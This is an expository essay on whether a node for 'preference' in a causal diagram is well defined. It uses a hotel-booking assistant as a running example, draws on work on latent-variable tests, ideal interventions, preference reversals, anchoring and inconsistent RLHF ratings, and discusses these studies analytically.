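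Let Z be any other variable, such as whether the assistant made a certain remark before asking the questions. If the model is structural, Z carries no information about the ratings once η is known. The average rating in a group with Z = z is therefore λᵢ times the group's average η, and the difference between two groups is

E[Xᵢ | Z = z] − E[Xᵢ | Z = z*] = λᵢ (E[η | Z = z] − E[η | Z = z*])

The bracket on the right is the same for every rating, so dividing each rating's difference by its loading must give the same value for all of them, even though nobody has observed η.

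In one hypothetical experiment, the assistant reminds a random half of travellers that they have an early start the next day. In a second, it compliments a random half, which makes them a little more agreeable about everything. Researchers estimate the loadings from travellers who heard neither remark.

| Statement | Loading | Rise after reminder | Rise ÷ loading | Rise after compliment | Rise ÷ loading |
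|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a quiet room | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Would rather have no bar | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Would pay for thick walls | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The reminder passes the test, since all three rises are what one would expect if it raised η by 0.5 and did nothing else. The compliment fails because every rating went up by the same amount, whereas a change in η would have moved the quiet-room rating twice as far as the thick-walls rating. At least some of the compliment's effect must have reached the answers by a route other than η, much as the leading question's effect does in the biased-report model. The average rating rises by 0.30 in both experiments, so the average alone can't distinguish them.

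The ratios are never exactly equal in real data, so VanderWeele and Vansteelandt provide a statistical test of whether they differ by more than chance would explain. A second version of the test does not need the loadings, but it requires Z to divide people into at least three groups. Each answer then gives at least two differences between groups, and the ratio of those differences must be the same for every answer.

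Z can also be a later event, even if other factors confound its relation to η. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used deaths over four years to test the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a widely used set of five statements that appears to have a single factor behind it. An earlier analysis had found that people who agreed more with four of the statements were 15% to 28% less likely to die in that time. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the difference was only 2%. With data from 12,135 people, the test rejected the structural model. If the model were true, a result this extreme would occur about once in 90 billion samples. The version of the test without loadings also rejected the model.

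A failure like this rules out a single variable as the only route, but it doesn't show which diagram is right. There could be several latent variables, or the answers could have effects of their own. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still think the scale is a useful measure of how satisfied people are. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, and becomes persuasive only if many different treatments and outcomes pass as well. Even then, η may not be the preference the modeller had in mind. The reminder about an early start might have changed what travellers will want at the hotel, or it might only have made them think about sleep while they answered three questions.

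### Using a score without a single cause

In *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020), VanderWeele, one of the test's inventors, argues that a set of answers almost always reflects several things at once. Psychologists traditionally choose between a reflective model, in which one latent variable causes the answers, and a formative model, in which the answers together make up the variable. VanderWeele thinks each is partly right. Researchers build their scores from answers, and the answers reflect something real, but it seldom has just one dimension.

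A score can nevertheless carry causal information. VanderWeele borrows a method that epidemiologists developed for treatments that come in several versions. Let A be the score, Y an outcome, and K whatever underlies the answers, with as many dimensions as it needs. Write Yₖ for the outcome a person would have if K were k. Among people who are alike in other relevant respects,

E[Y | A = 6] − E[Y | A = 5] = Σₖ E[Yₖ] P(k | A = 6) − Σₖ E[Yₖ] P(k | A = 5)

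The right-hand side describes an imaginary randomized trial. Each person in one group receives a value of K drawn at random from the values among people who score 6, and each person in the other group receives a value drawn the same way from people who score 5. The equation holds if nothing else confounds the effect of K on the outcome and the score adds no information about the outcome once K is known.

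Suppose some travellers want quiet so they can sleep and others so they can work, and all of them end up in the lively hotel. Of those who wanted to sleep, 90% complain, compared with 40% of those who wanted to work. If 70% of the travellers who score 6 wanted to sleep, then 75% of them complain (63% + 12%). If only 40% of those who score 5 wanted to sleep, then 60% of them complain (36% + 24%). The difference of 15 percentage points is a real causal contrast between two mixtures of reasons, but it is not the effect of one more point of "preference for quiet". At a conference where half the travellers at each score wanted to sleep and half to work, the difference would be zero.

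On this approach, a good fit to the one-factor model is neither necessary nor sufficient for using a single score. But a single score can hide differences between its components. VanderWeele describes a study of 76,362 nurses that measured social integration by adding up marital status, close friends, community groups and attendance at religious services. The most integrated quarter developed coronary heart disease at a rate 21% lower than the least integrated quarter. When the four components were analyzed separately, only frequent religious attendance showed a clear association, and the estimates for the other three were close to zero.

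VanderWeele also concedes that when nobody knows what K contains, nobody could run the imaginary trial, and it is hard to judge whether the analysis has dealt with confounding. An assistant could still use the travellers' scores to predict complaints. But if it persuaded a traveller to raise their score from 5 to 6, it would have no reason to expect the chance of a complaint to rise by 15 points, because the traveller's reasons for wanting quiet might not have changed.

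## Saying what it would mean to set a preference

A traveller's score for quiet can rise while their reasons stay the same, so a modeller who writes do(preference = quiet) has to say what the intervention would change. Philosophers of science have worked out conditions for specifying such a change, mostly with medical and social variables in mind. These conditions also apply to preferences, though they are an awkward case.

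### Ideal interventions

The philosopher James Woodward defines an intervention relative to two variables, a supposed cause X and a supposed effect Y. As Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, sets out the definition, an intervention I on X is ideal for studying Y if it meets three conditions:

- I causes X and cuts X off from its other causes.
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
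- I is statistically independent of every other cause of Y that works by a route bypassing X.

Let X be whether a traveller wants the quiet hotel, and Y whether the traveller books it. To cut X off from its other causes, an intervention would have to stop the traveller's tiredness and memories of past trips from influencing what they want. If an assistant remarks on sleep and also moves the quiet hotel to the top of the list, it can affect Y by a route that bypasses X, because people tend to book what they see first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a medical example of the same fault, in which a drug has no effect but the act of taking it helps patients recover. If the assistant makes the remark only to business travellers, it violates the independence condition, since their employers may have a discount at the quiet hotel that would also encourage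 them to book it.

The ideal interventions that define the effect of X on Y need only be conceivable. For example, there may be no physical way to change the moon's distance from the earth without also disturbing the tides in some other way, such as through the pull of whatever object moved the moon. But we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if only the distance changed. Woodward argues that this is enough to make sense of the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides.

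### Well-defined interventions

Researchers rarely have an ideal intervention, so Dong proposes a separate test for the ones they do have. An intervention on X is well-defined for a particular study if

1. the effect of X on Y is determinate, or close enough, under conceivable ideal interventions, and
2. researchers can identify that effect from the available intervention reasonably unambiguously, either directly or by some indirect method.

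Dong calls this a sketch and doubts that anyone will find a rigorous definition, because what counts as suitable depends on a study's aims and data. Still, the sketch separates two kinds of failure that call for different responses. Every available experiment may be too crude to find a determinate effect, or there may be no determinate effect for even a faultless experiment to find.

Dong uses total cholesterol as an example of a variable whose effect isn't determinate. Total cholesterol has two main components, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A medium total can consist of medium amounts of both, or of a lot of LDL and very little HDL, and these combinations affect the heart differently. Setting the total to "medium" therefore doesn't determine the outcome, even if the intervention is carried out ideally. In an imagined trial, patients who keep a medium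 total through diet are 20% less likely to develop heart disease than patients who keep a high one. This doesn't show that lowering total cholesterol from high to medium cuts the risk by 20%, because a medium total with a different mix of LDL and HDL could have a different effect.

Better statistics would not help, because the problem is not confounding. Holding HDL fixed while changing total cholesterol does not make the total well defined either, since that only changes LDL. Dong proposes replacing the total with its two components. The traveller's score for quiet has the same problem if it combines wanting to sleep with wanting to work, because the two lead to different numbers of complaints.

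A variable can also have different effects in different settings. Two habitats with the same biodiversity may differ in stability because their species interact differently. Dong thinks nearly every high-level variable is like this to some degree, and that researchers can often handle this by comparing similar cases. Coarse variables are easier to measure than fine ones and apply to more cases. A modeller can keep the variable "wants quiet" even if tired travellers act on it a little more reliably than rested ones.

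Race poses a different problem because people disagree about what the variable is. If race were biological, an intervention might change someone's genes, but probably no shared set of gene variants identifies each race, so it is unclear which genes to change. If race is partly a matter of upbringing, the intervention has to change upbringing as well. And if belonging to a race by definition requires having ancestors of that race, nobody can change a person's race without changing their ancestors' race too. These interventions have different effects, and more data would not show which one is the intervention on race. Dong concludes that researchers should by default avoid using race as a cause, and that anyone who does use it should explain which concept they mean.

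"Preference" is open to a similar dispute, since people use the word for a judgment, a disposition or a pattern of choices. The argument about ancestry also has a counterpart here, because some people would call a preference genuine only if the person reached it without outside pressure. On that view, the history of a preference is part of what it is. Setting a genuine preference would therefore require changing how the traveller came to have it, which no question an assistant asks tonight could do. A modeller who means only the traveller's current ranking of two hotels avoids this difficulty, but can't claim that the node stands for what the traveller genuinely wants.

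One possible solution is to simplify the case. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagines a society whose two racial groups are identical in education, experience and every other possible cause of wages, and argues that a wage gap between them could only be due to race. Dong replies that race in such a society is no longer the concept people argue about in ours. The same reply applies to assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues gave players a house to build, and could have changed a player's goal by assigning a different house, which is about as clean as an intervention on a goal can be. But a goal assigned by an experimenter is much simpler than a traveller's half-formed wish for a restful night.

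### Whether anyone has to be able to do it

Researchers have argued for decades about whether a variable can be a cause if nobody can manipulate it directly. The statistician Paul Holland took the strictest view, that a cause must be something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment. Dong explains a treatment as something one can define and apply independently of the person who receives it, such as a drug or a diet. An attribute, such as obesity, is part of what the person is like, and changing it means changing other things about them. On Holland's view, a remark about sleep could cause a booking, but the traveller's desire for quiet could not. Dong considers this view too restrictive, because scientists routinely and successfully treat attributes such as mass and chemical composition as causes.

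A later view states the requirement as consistency, meaning that different ways of setting X to x must lead to the same outcome, or at least to the same probabilities of each outcome. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) argue that studies of obesity and mortality violate this condition because they don't specify how people's body mass index is supposed to change. Someone might reach the same index through exercise or diet and have a different risk of death in each case. Hernán and Taubman recommend that researchers study behaviour people can modify if they want to inform policy.

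A causal claim is partly a claim about what would happen if the cause were different, so the claim is unclear if nobody can say what "different" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a variable whose values are lizard, kitten and raven. No one has a coherent idea of what it would be for a lizard to become a kitten, even though it is easy to write an equation in which that change makes the animal warm-blooded. A change in someone's preference between two hotels is easier to make sense of, since the same traveller can want quiet on Monday and a lively bar on Friday.

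Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that Hernán and Taubman confuse a cause with the instruments people use to change it. For Pearl, do(obesity = x) sets obesity directly, without diet or exercise, and the body then responds to it as usual. If diet and exercise lead to different death rates, the difference comes from their side effects. Similarly, nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing the volume, temperature or amount of air, and each of those changes has its own side effects, but people can still say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is.

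Pearl also thinks that effects of this kind are useful to people who care only about practical measures. A health department might be able to restrict cigarette advertising but not smoking. If careful research had found that smoking had no effect on cancer, the department would know at once that neither advertising bans nor cigarette taxes could reduce cancer by reducing smoking. The effect of smoking is also likely to be similar in another country, while the effect of an advertisement may differ.

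Pearl is right that an instrument's side effects are no reason to reject the variable it changes. But this reply doesn't solve the harder problem of specifying what a preference consists of. Pearl concedes that body mass index is a crude proxy, and that a proper description of obesity would list many factors. Once the list is complete, it doesn't matter how the factors got their values. Nobody has such a list for "wants quiet", so do(preference = quiet) could stand for many different changes inside the traveller's head. Dong similarly complains that Pearl treats race as if it were no more troublesome than obesity.

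Dong thinks inconsistent results can have more than one cause. The effect of obesity itself may vary, because excess fat harms people in several different ways, in which case researchers should consider replacing the variable. Or the effect may be the same every time, and the studies disagree only because exercise and dieting have different side effects. Researchers can then keep the variable and try to correct for the side effects. Hernán and Taubman's argument doesn't establish which explanation is true, and Dong thinks the answer depends partly on the physiology of fat tissue.

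The encyclopedia distinguishes writers who let a modeller set any variable in a model to any value from those who require that the intervention be possible. They mean possible in the weak sense that a well-supported theory describes the intervention coherently and predicts what would follow. The moon example meets this requirement, but the lizard example does not. The requirement seems right for deciding whether a preference node belongs in a diagram, because without it every such node would qualify.

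### Three ways to make a traveller want quiet

An assistant can make the traveller want quiet in several ways. It can tell them about noise, ask a leading question about a good night's rest, or keep booking quiet hotels until the traveller comes to like them. Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference on human behaviour*, make the same observation about happiness. A self-help workshop, exercise and an imaginary happiness pill might all make people happier, but the added happiness might not have the same effect on health in each case.

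In an invented experiment, researchers randomly assign 400 travellers to four groups of 100. All of them would want the lively hotel if the assistant left them alone. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each of the assistant's methods works on everyone. Travellers make their own bookings, and a few in every group book against their preference because of the price. A year later, all the travellers return to the same town and book again without the assistant.

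| What the assistant does | Want quiet tonight | Book quiet tonight | Book quiet next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Gives noise readings from the street | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Asks the leading question | 100 | 90 | 25 |
| Arranges repeated quiet stays beforehand | 100 | 90 | 60 |

All three methods raise tonight's quiet bookings by 80 percentage points. A modeller can put that number on the arrow from tonight's preference to tonight's booking without knowing where the preference came from. An untried method, such as a bribe, might still give a different result.

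Next year's bookings, however, rise by 50 points after the noise readings, 40 after the quiet stays and only 5 after the leading question, so we can't get a single figure from the table alone for how much wanting quiet tonight affects next year's booking.

Dong's distinction matters here because side effects might explain the disagreement. A traveller who has seen the noise readings still knows a year later that the street is loud, and this knowledge can affect next year's booking without going through tonight's preference. For obesity, Dong suggests that researchers might estimate such a side effect separately and subtract it. Suppose another 300 travellers have a friend's wedding party at the lively hotel, so they want to stay there tonight whatever the assistant does. The researchers give noise readings to a random third of them, arrange earlier quiet stays for another third, and leave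 the rest alone. Next year, 65% of those who saw the readings book the quiet hotel, as do 55% of those who had the quiet stays and 20% of the others.

The readings therefore raise next year's quiet bookings by 45 points among people who did not want quiet tonight, and the quiet stays raise them by 35. Subtracting these side effects from the original results leaves 5 points for the readings (50 − 45) and 5 for the stays (40 − 35), which matches the 5 points for the leading question if the question has no side effects of its own. Tonight's preference then has a small but well-defined effect on next year's booking, and the modeller can keep the node. The calculation assumes that wedding guests otherwise respond like everyone else and that the side effects are the same size whether or not someone wants quiet tonight.

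If 20% of the wedding guests had booked the quiet hotel next year whatever the assistant did, there would be no side effects to subtract, and the 50, 40 and 5 points would all have to come from tonight's preference. A preference based on knowledge of the street would last, while one prompted by a leading question would mostly fade. "Wants quiet" would then, like total cholesterol, be one label for states with different consequences, and the modeller would need to split the node.

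Even in that case, the effect on tonight's booking would be well-defined. Dong stresses that whether an intervention is well-defined always depends on the effect in question, so interventions on X can be well-defined for one outcome and ill-defined for another. Total cholesterol may have a determinate effect on some health outcome other than heart disease. Bailey and colleagues note that timing alone can make the difference: an alcoholic drink may make someone more confident for an evening, but a researcher who measures their confidence a week later will probably find no effect. An assistant that books one night's stay and is scored the next morning could safely use a preference node that would mislead an assistant meant to serve the same traveller for years.

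### Changing one mental state at a time

In the invented experiment, the researchers know exactly who wants quiet and can measure each side effect. The philosopher Markus Eronen thinks that real psychological experiments are seldom like this. In *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (2020), he argues that interventions on mental states are usually "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once. A remark about a good night's rest might make a traveller want quiet, but it might also make them feel more tired, worry about tomorrow's meeting, or suspect that the assistant is recommending one of the hotels. Any of these could affect the booking. Bailey and colleagues, who include Eronen, ask how anyone could change a person's happiness without also changing their mood.

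Psychological interventions are also usually soft. They influence a mental state without cutting it off from its other causes, so a traveller who hears the remark will still take account of the price and how they slept last time. It is hard to see how they could do otherwise, because an intervention that fully met Woodward's condition would have to make the preference stop responding to the traveller's own reasons. According to Kaiserman's *Interventionism and mental surgery* (2018), the philosopher John Campbell has claimed that this demand for surgical precision means Woodward's kind of account needs amending before it can apply to psychology.

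These faults would be less serious if researchers could check what an intervention had changed, but Eronen argues that they often can't do so reliably. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (2022), which cites the argument, found that experimenters who tried to make climate change feel nearer or further away often failed their own checks that they had succeeded. In *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (2024), Eronen explains why such checks are difficult. An answer can measure a mental state only if the state helps cause the answer, and many psychological terms don't pick out a single state that could do this. Patients who report "impaired concentration" may mean that their mind goes blank, that unwanted thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off the topic. A traveller who ticks "I want a quiet room" could also mean several things.

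Eronen's remaining objection is that experiments in psychology typically reveal average effects in a group, which don't show what causes what in any one member. Suppose noise readings make half of all travellers switch from the hotel on the lively street to the quiet one, while the other half switch from the quiet hotel to the lively street because they take the noise as a sign that it's fun. The average effect on preferences is zero, although the readings changed everybody's mind. This is a particular problem for a preference node, which usually stands for what one person wants.

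Michael Rescorla is more optimistic. In *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* (2018), he argues that psychologists explain what people do by specifying how their behavior would have differed if an intervention had altered certain factors, including their mental states. Many of his examples come from Bayesian theories of perception, which treat seeing as combining evidence from the eyes with prior expectations. Such theories explain why a shaded disc looks like a bump and not a hollow by supposing that the visual system expects light from above. They also predict how the disc would look to someone who expected light from below, whether or not anyone can produce that expectation cleanly.

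Rescorla and Eronen could both be right, because their arguments address different halves of Dong's definition. Rescorla gives reasons to think that mental states can have determinate effects under conceivable interventions. Eronen doubts that researchers can identify those effects with the interventions they have. But Rescorla's best examples come from a field with a mathematical theory that can predict the effects of changing someone's expectations about light, roughly as Newton's theory predicts the effects of changing the moon's position. No comparable theory predicts what a traveller would do if only their preference for quiet changed, so the case for a determinate effect is also weaker for that preference.

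Imperfect interventions can nevertheless reveal a good deal. Dong points out that soft interventions can yield reliable estimates, and the reason is easy to see in an example. Half of a group of travellers, chosen at random, hear a remark about sleep before making their own bookings. The remark raises the share who want quiet from 50% to 80%. As before, 90% of those who want quiet book it, and so do 10% of those who don't. Quiet bookings then rise from 50% to 74%. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, gives the general rule for a simple linear chain from an intervention I through X to Y:

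effect of I on Y = (effect of I on X) × (effect of X on Y)

The rise in bookings is 0.24 and the rise in wanting quiet is 0.30, so the effect of wanting quiet is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80, or 80 percentage points. This is correct even though the remark did not change anyone's other reasons.

If the remark also leads another 6 in every 100 travellers to book the quiet hotel just to please the assistant, bookings rise by 30 points and the estimate becomes 0.30 / 0.30 = 1, which is too high. Researchers who can measure this side effect separately can subtract it and recover 0.80. Conversely, someone who already knew that the effect was 0.80 could use Pearl's rule to calculate that the remark adds 24 points through the preference, and infer that the other 6 came by another route.

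Dong's reassurance mainly concerns interventions that break one of Woodward's conditions, and Dong suspects that those that break two or three will rarely be good enough in practice. This matters for psychology because Eronen claims that psychological interventions typically break two, being both fat-handed and soft. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Eronen went further and held that there were no conceptual tools yet for drawing causal conclusions from interventions with both faults. That seems too strong, since the remark about sleep has both faults and we can still recover the correct answer. But we can do so only because the assignment was random and the size of the side effect was known, and Eronen doubts that researchers can usually find out that size.

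When they can't, Bailey and colleagues recommend comparing several interventions that probably have different side effects. If noise readings, a leading question and a free pair of earplugs to try at home all gave an estimate near 80 points, side effects would be unlikely to have produced the same figure each time. This is good advice for a researcher with many travellers, but an assistant with only one can't give that person three separate first impressions of a hotel.

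All of these estimates also depend on knowing how far the intervention changed the preference, which researchers can usually judge only from what people say. In the biased-report model of the hotel booking, the leading question raises the share of "quiet" answers by 30 points without changing what anyone wants. If those travellers made their own bookings, the bookings would not change either. A researcher who treated the change in answers as a change in preferences would divide the zero change in bookings by 0.30 and conclude that wanting a quiet hotel has no effect on booking one.

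## Testing whether different questions find the same preference

Researchers can usually infer what a traveller prefers only from the traveller's answers and choices. They can check these by asking about the same preference in more than one way. Slovic compares this to finding the heavier of two suitcases, either by putting them on opposite sides of a balance or by weighing each one on a scale. Both methods pick out the same suitcase. Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking about a preference also agree.

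Suppose a causal diagram has arrows from one preference node to both a choice and a price, and no arrow from the kind of question to either answer. The diagram then implies procedure invariance, so apart from random error, people should put the higher price on the option they would choose.

### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. A typical pair of bets, in chips worth 25 cents each, was:

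- Safe bet: an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- Long shot: a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

The safe bet and the long shot are both worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers first chose between them, and later gave the lowest price they would sell each for. They chose the two bets about equally often, but put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

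Random error doesn't explain this well. If exactly half of the gamblers chose each bet, the figures imply that about 89% of those who chose the long shot also priced it higher. Knowing which bet someone chose therefore barely helped predict which one they would price higher, although in the simple diagram both answers come from the same preference.

People can lose money because of this inconsistency. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet but values it at 7 chips and the long shot at 12, and is willing to trade at those prices. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for 12 chips, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for 7. The person is now 5 chips poorer and hasn't played either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people stuck to their answers even though this let the experimenters keep taking their money.

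The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted even when they offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions. Another economist, Robert Reilly, put the money on a desk in front of the participants, which made reversals somewhat less common but did not eliminate them.

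A reversal can arise in two ways. A person's choices might form a circle, in which case no ranking could produce them, or the choices might follow a ranking that the prices don't match. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities by adding choices between each bet and a sum of cash. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $6 and the long shot at $10. If they would take the long shot over $8, and $8 over the safe bet, their choices form a circle. If they would take $8 over the long shot, their choices can still follow a ranking, but they have priced at $10 something they would give up for $8. In the experiment, only 10% of reversals involved a circle, while nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot.

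This is fairly good news for a modeller who wants a preference node, since most of these people's choices were compatible with some ranking. The modeller could keep a fixed preference between the bets and add an arrow from the kind of question to the answer, as in the biased-report model of the hotel booking. A plausible explanation for the bias is that a question about price draws attention to the sums of money a bet could pay. When Slovic and other researchers replaced the money with prizes such as dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

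But the modeller would still have to decide which answer is closer to the truth, and choices can be skewed too. In another experiment, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make them equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would choose the programme that saved more lives. Slovic argues that people give more weight to the most important feature when they choose than when they fill in a missing figure. The long shot is "overpriced" only relative to people's choices, and those choices may not show what they really want.

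### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

The size of a prize is relevant to what a bet is worth, but *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) used irrelevant numbers. Fifty-five business students saw six products, including computer accessories, wine and chocolates. They said whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. The fifth of the students with the highest numbers were willing to pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest numbers.

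Psychologists call such a number an anchor. The anchor had much less effect on how students ranked similar products. Around 95% of them valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine more than an ordinary one. A node for "would rather have the keyboard than the trackball" therefore looks reasonable for these students, but a node for "the keyboard is worth $40 to me" does not.

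The students may not have known how much they would enjoy the products. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues played people 30 seconds of an unpleasant, high-pitched sound and asked whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents or, in another group, for 50 cents. Participants then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for various lengths of time. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for about 40. The gap did not close over nine rounds, even though people kept hearing the sound and being paid for it. Within each group, people sensibly asked for more money to hear the sound for longer.

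Another experiment shows how someone can give sensible-looking prices without having had a price in mind beforehand. Some participants priced a 100-second sound first, then one of 300 seconds, then one of 600. Others went in the opposite order. The two groups' opening prices were not very far apart, at $3.78 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600. The first group then raised its price for the longer sound and the second lowered its price for the shorter one, so they asked $5.56 and $3.65 for the same 300-second sound. By the end, the first group wanted $7.15 for 600 seconds and the second wanted $2.01 for 100. Each participant's three prices would still look reasonable on their own.

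Ariely and colleagues conclude that the first price a person gives is partly arbitrary, and that people then keep their later prices consistent with it. This is a problem for any test that infers a preference from consistent answers, since the answers may be consistent only because the person remembers the first one.

Later research suggests that anchoring of valuations is real but weaker than these results imply. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe earlier findings on preferences as inconsistent, unlike the robust effects found for factual estimates. The economist Zacharias Maniadis and co-authors combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. Real financial incentives made no discernible difference. Anchors that were not random had larger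 effects, which suggests that people sometimes treat the number as a hint about what the product is worth. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found a larger effect across many kinds of judgment. People who saw a high anchor gave answers about 0.8 standard deviations above those who saw a low one, but the effect was weaker or absent when the number was merely nearby and people weren't asked to compare anything with it. An assistant that mentions a price in passing may therefore have little effect on the traveller's next answer, while one that asks "Would you pay $200?" may well change it.

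### Whether experience uncovers a preference or makes one

People in these experiments were mostly answering unfamiliar questions. Plott, whose own experiments had failed to remove preference reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but may need practice and feedback to discover them. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson similarly argues that some preferences are inherent, meaning that they can lie dormant until a person tries the right product and do not depend on how anyone asks about them. On either view, an inconsistent first answer is a bad measurement of a preference the person already had.

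Some evidence fits this well. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated preference reversals in markets that gave people repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied how preferences become stable. In their example, an expectant father can't decide whether a heavy pushchair would be better because it is more stable or worse because it is harder to steer. A parent who has owned a heavy one knows she wants a light one.

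In the first experiment, 84 students learned about annoying sounds that varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned towards the students' pay. One group only read descriptions, and another also heard the sounds. A third group made easy choices, in which one sound earned fewer points than the other but was otherwise identical. A fourth made hard choices, in which a sound that earned more points was, for instance, also louder. Everyone then chose between new sounds. Preferences stabilized fastest among the students who had made hard choices. In two further experiments, the act of choosing, and choosing repeatedly, also made preferences more stable.

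It is much less clear that these students discovered a preference they already had. Someone who has to trade loudness against points may find out how much they have always disliked loud noises, or may settle on a rule such as "never go above level 8" and then follow it. Either would make later choices more stable. The experiment compared ways of gaining experience, and stability alone can't show whether the preferences existed before that experience.

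The market experiments have the same limitation. A trader who chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher can stop losing money by lowering that price or by choosing the long shot from then on. Either change removes the inconsistency, but the two leave the trader with opposite rankings. A penalty for inconsistency gives people a reason to adopt a ranking, whether or not they had one before.

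A more informative test starts people off differently and checks whether they end up in the same place. If experience uncovers a preference, it should gradually erase the influence of an arbitrary starting point. Ariely and colleagues ran such a test with auctions, in which groups of six to eight people bid for the chance to earn money by listening to the sound. Some groups had first considered hearing it for 10 cents and others for a dollar. Bids within each group moved closer together over nine rounds, but the groups did not approach a common price. The average payment for a sound was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. Here the market seems to have helped people agree on a price influenced by an arbitrary number.

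If the groups did end up with the same preferences, this would support Plott's hypothesis, though not conclusively. Suppose an assistant asks half of a group of travellers about rest and the other half about going out, and all of them then spend a week in each hotel. If 65% of each half end up preferring the quiet one, the wording of the first question no longer affects how many prefer it. But the two weeks might have created this preference, as repeated tasting can create a liking for olives. Even then, the travellers would have arrived with a disposition to like quiet after trying it. An assistant planning a long series of trips could reasonably use that disposition as its preference node, but one booking tonight's room could not assume that the traveller already wants quiet.

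### Two meanings of "constructed"

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of the word "constructed". In *Values and preferences* (2011), Warren, McGraw and Van Boven distinguish a preference that varies with context from one that a person calculates while making a judgment or choice. They argue that all preferences vary with context, because context influences people's goals and nearly everything else about how they choose. Many preferences are also calculated, to a degree that depends on people's goals, mental limits and experience.

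Whether someone remembers a preference or works it out on the spot doesn't determine whether it stays the same across different questions. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 has to calculate the answer, but gets 408 however a teacher words the question. A traveller who has never slept well in noisy places might likewise work out on the spot that the quiet hotel is better, and would reach the same conclusion whether the assistant asked about rest, nightlife or price. Another traveller might have decided years ago to stay somewhere quiet for work and somewhere lively on holiday. This traveller remembers the preference, but the answer changes with the purpose of the trip.

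Procedure invariance requires only that the answer stay the same however the question is asked. The traveller who sleeps badly would meet this requirement, so a modeller could represent that preference with a node upstream of the question, even though the traveller had never compared these two hotels. The node would stand for whatever leads the traveller to the same answer each time. Evidence that people calculate a preference when asked therefore does not by itself rule out such a node. The modeller also needs to know whether a different question would have led to a different result.

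### Inconsistent ratings in AI training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI models on human ratings. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for signs that no stable preference lies behind such ratings. They distinguish four types of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion. A constructed preference carries some information about what the person cares about but may change with the context. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing task or an inattentive rater. A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, which may not be fully settled.

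The researchers recommend checking whether a person gives similar answers when the same question is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its options in a different order. They associate disagreement over time mainly with non-attitudes, and disagreement across wordings mainly with constructed preferences. Changing the order can reveal people who pick the first acceptable option to save effort. They also suggest checking whether a person takes a consistent position on different items that involve the same value.

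They ran the check over time on PRISM, a dataset in which some people rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They took 44 cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale and sorted them by type.

| Type | Cases | Example of one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
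| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The researchers sorted only cases that were already inconsistent, so the 57% figure for non-attitudes doesn't apply to ratings in general. They also relied on their own view of what a person could plausibly care about. They called the ratings of the greeting non-attitudes because they saw nothing in it to have a preference about, and called the ratings of the Kanye West reply constructed because a reader could see it as either balanced or evasive. This seems sensible, but the ratings alone don't distinguish the two types.

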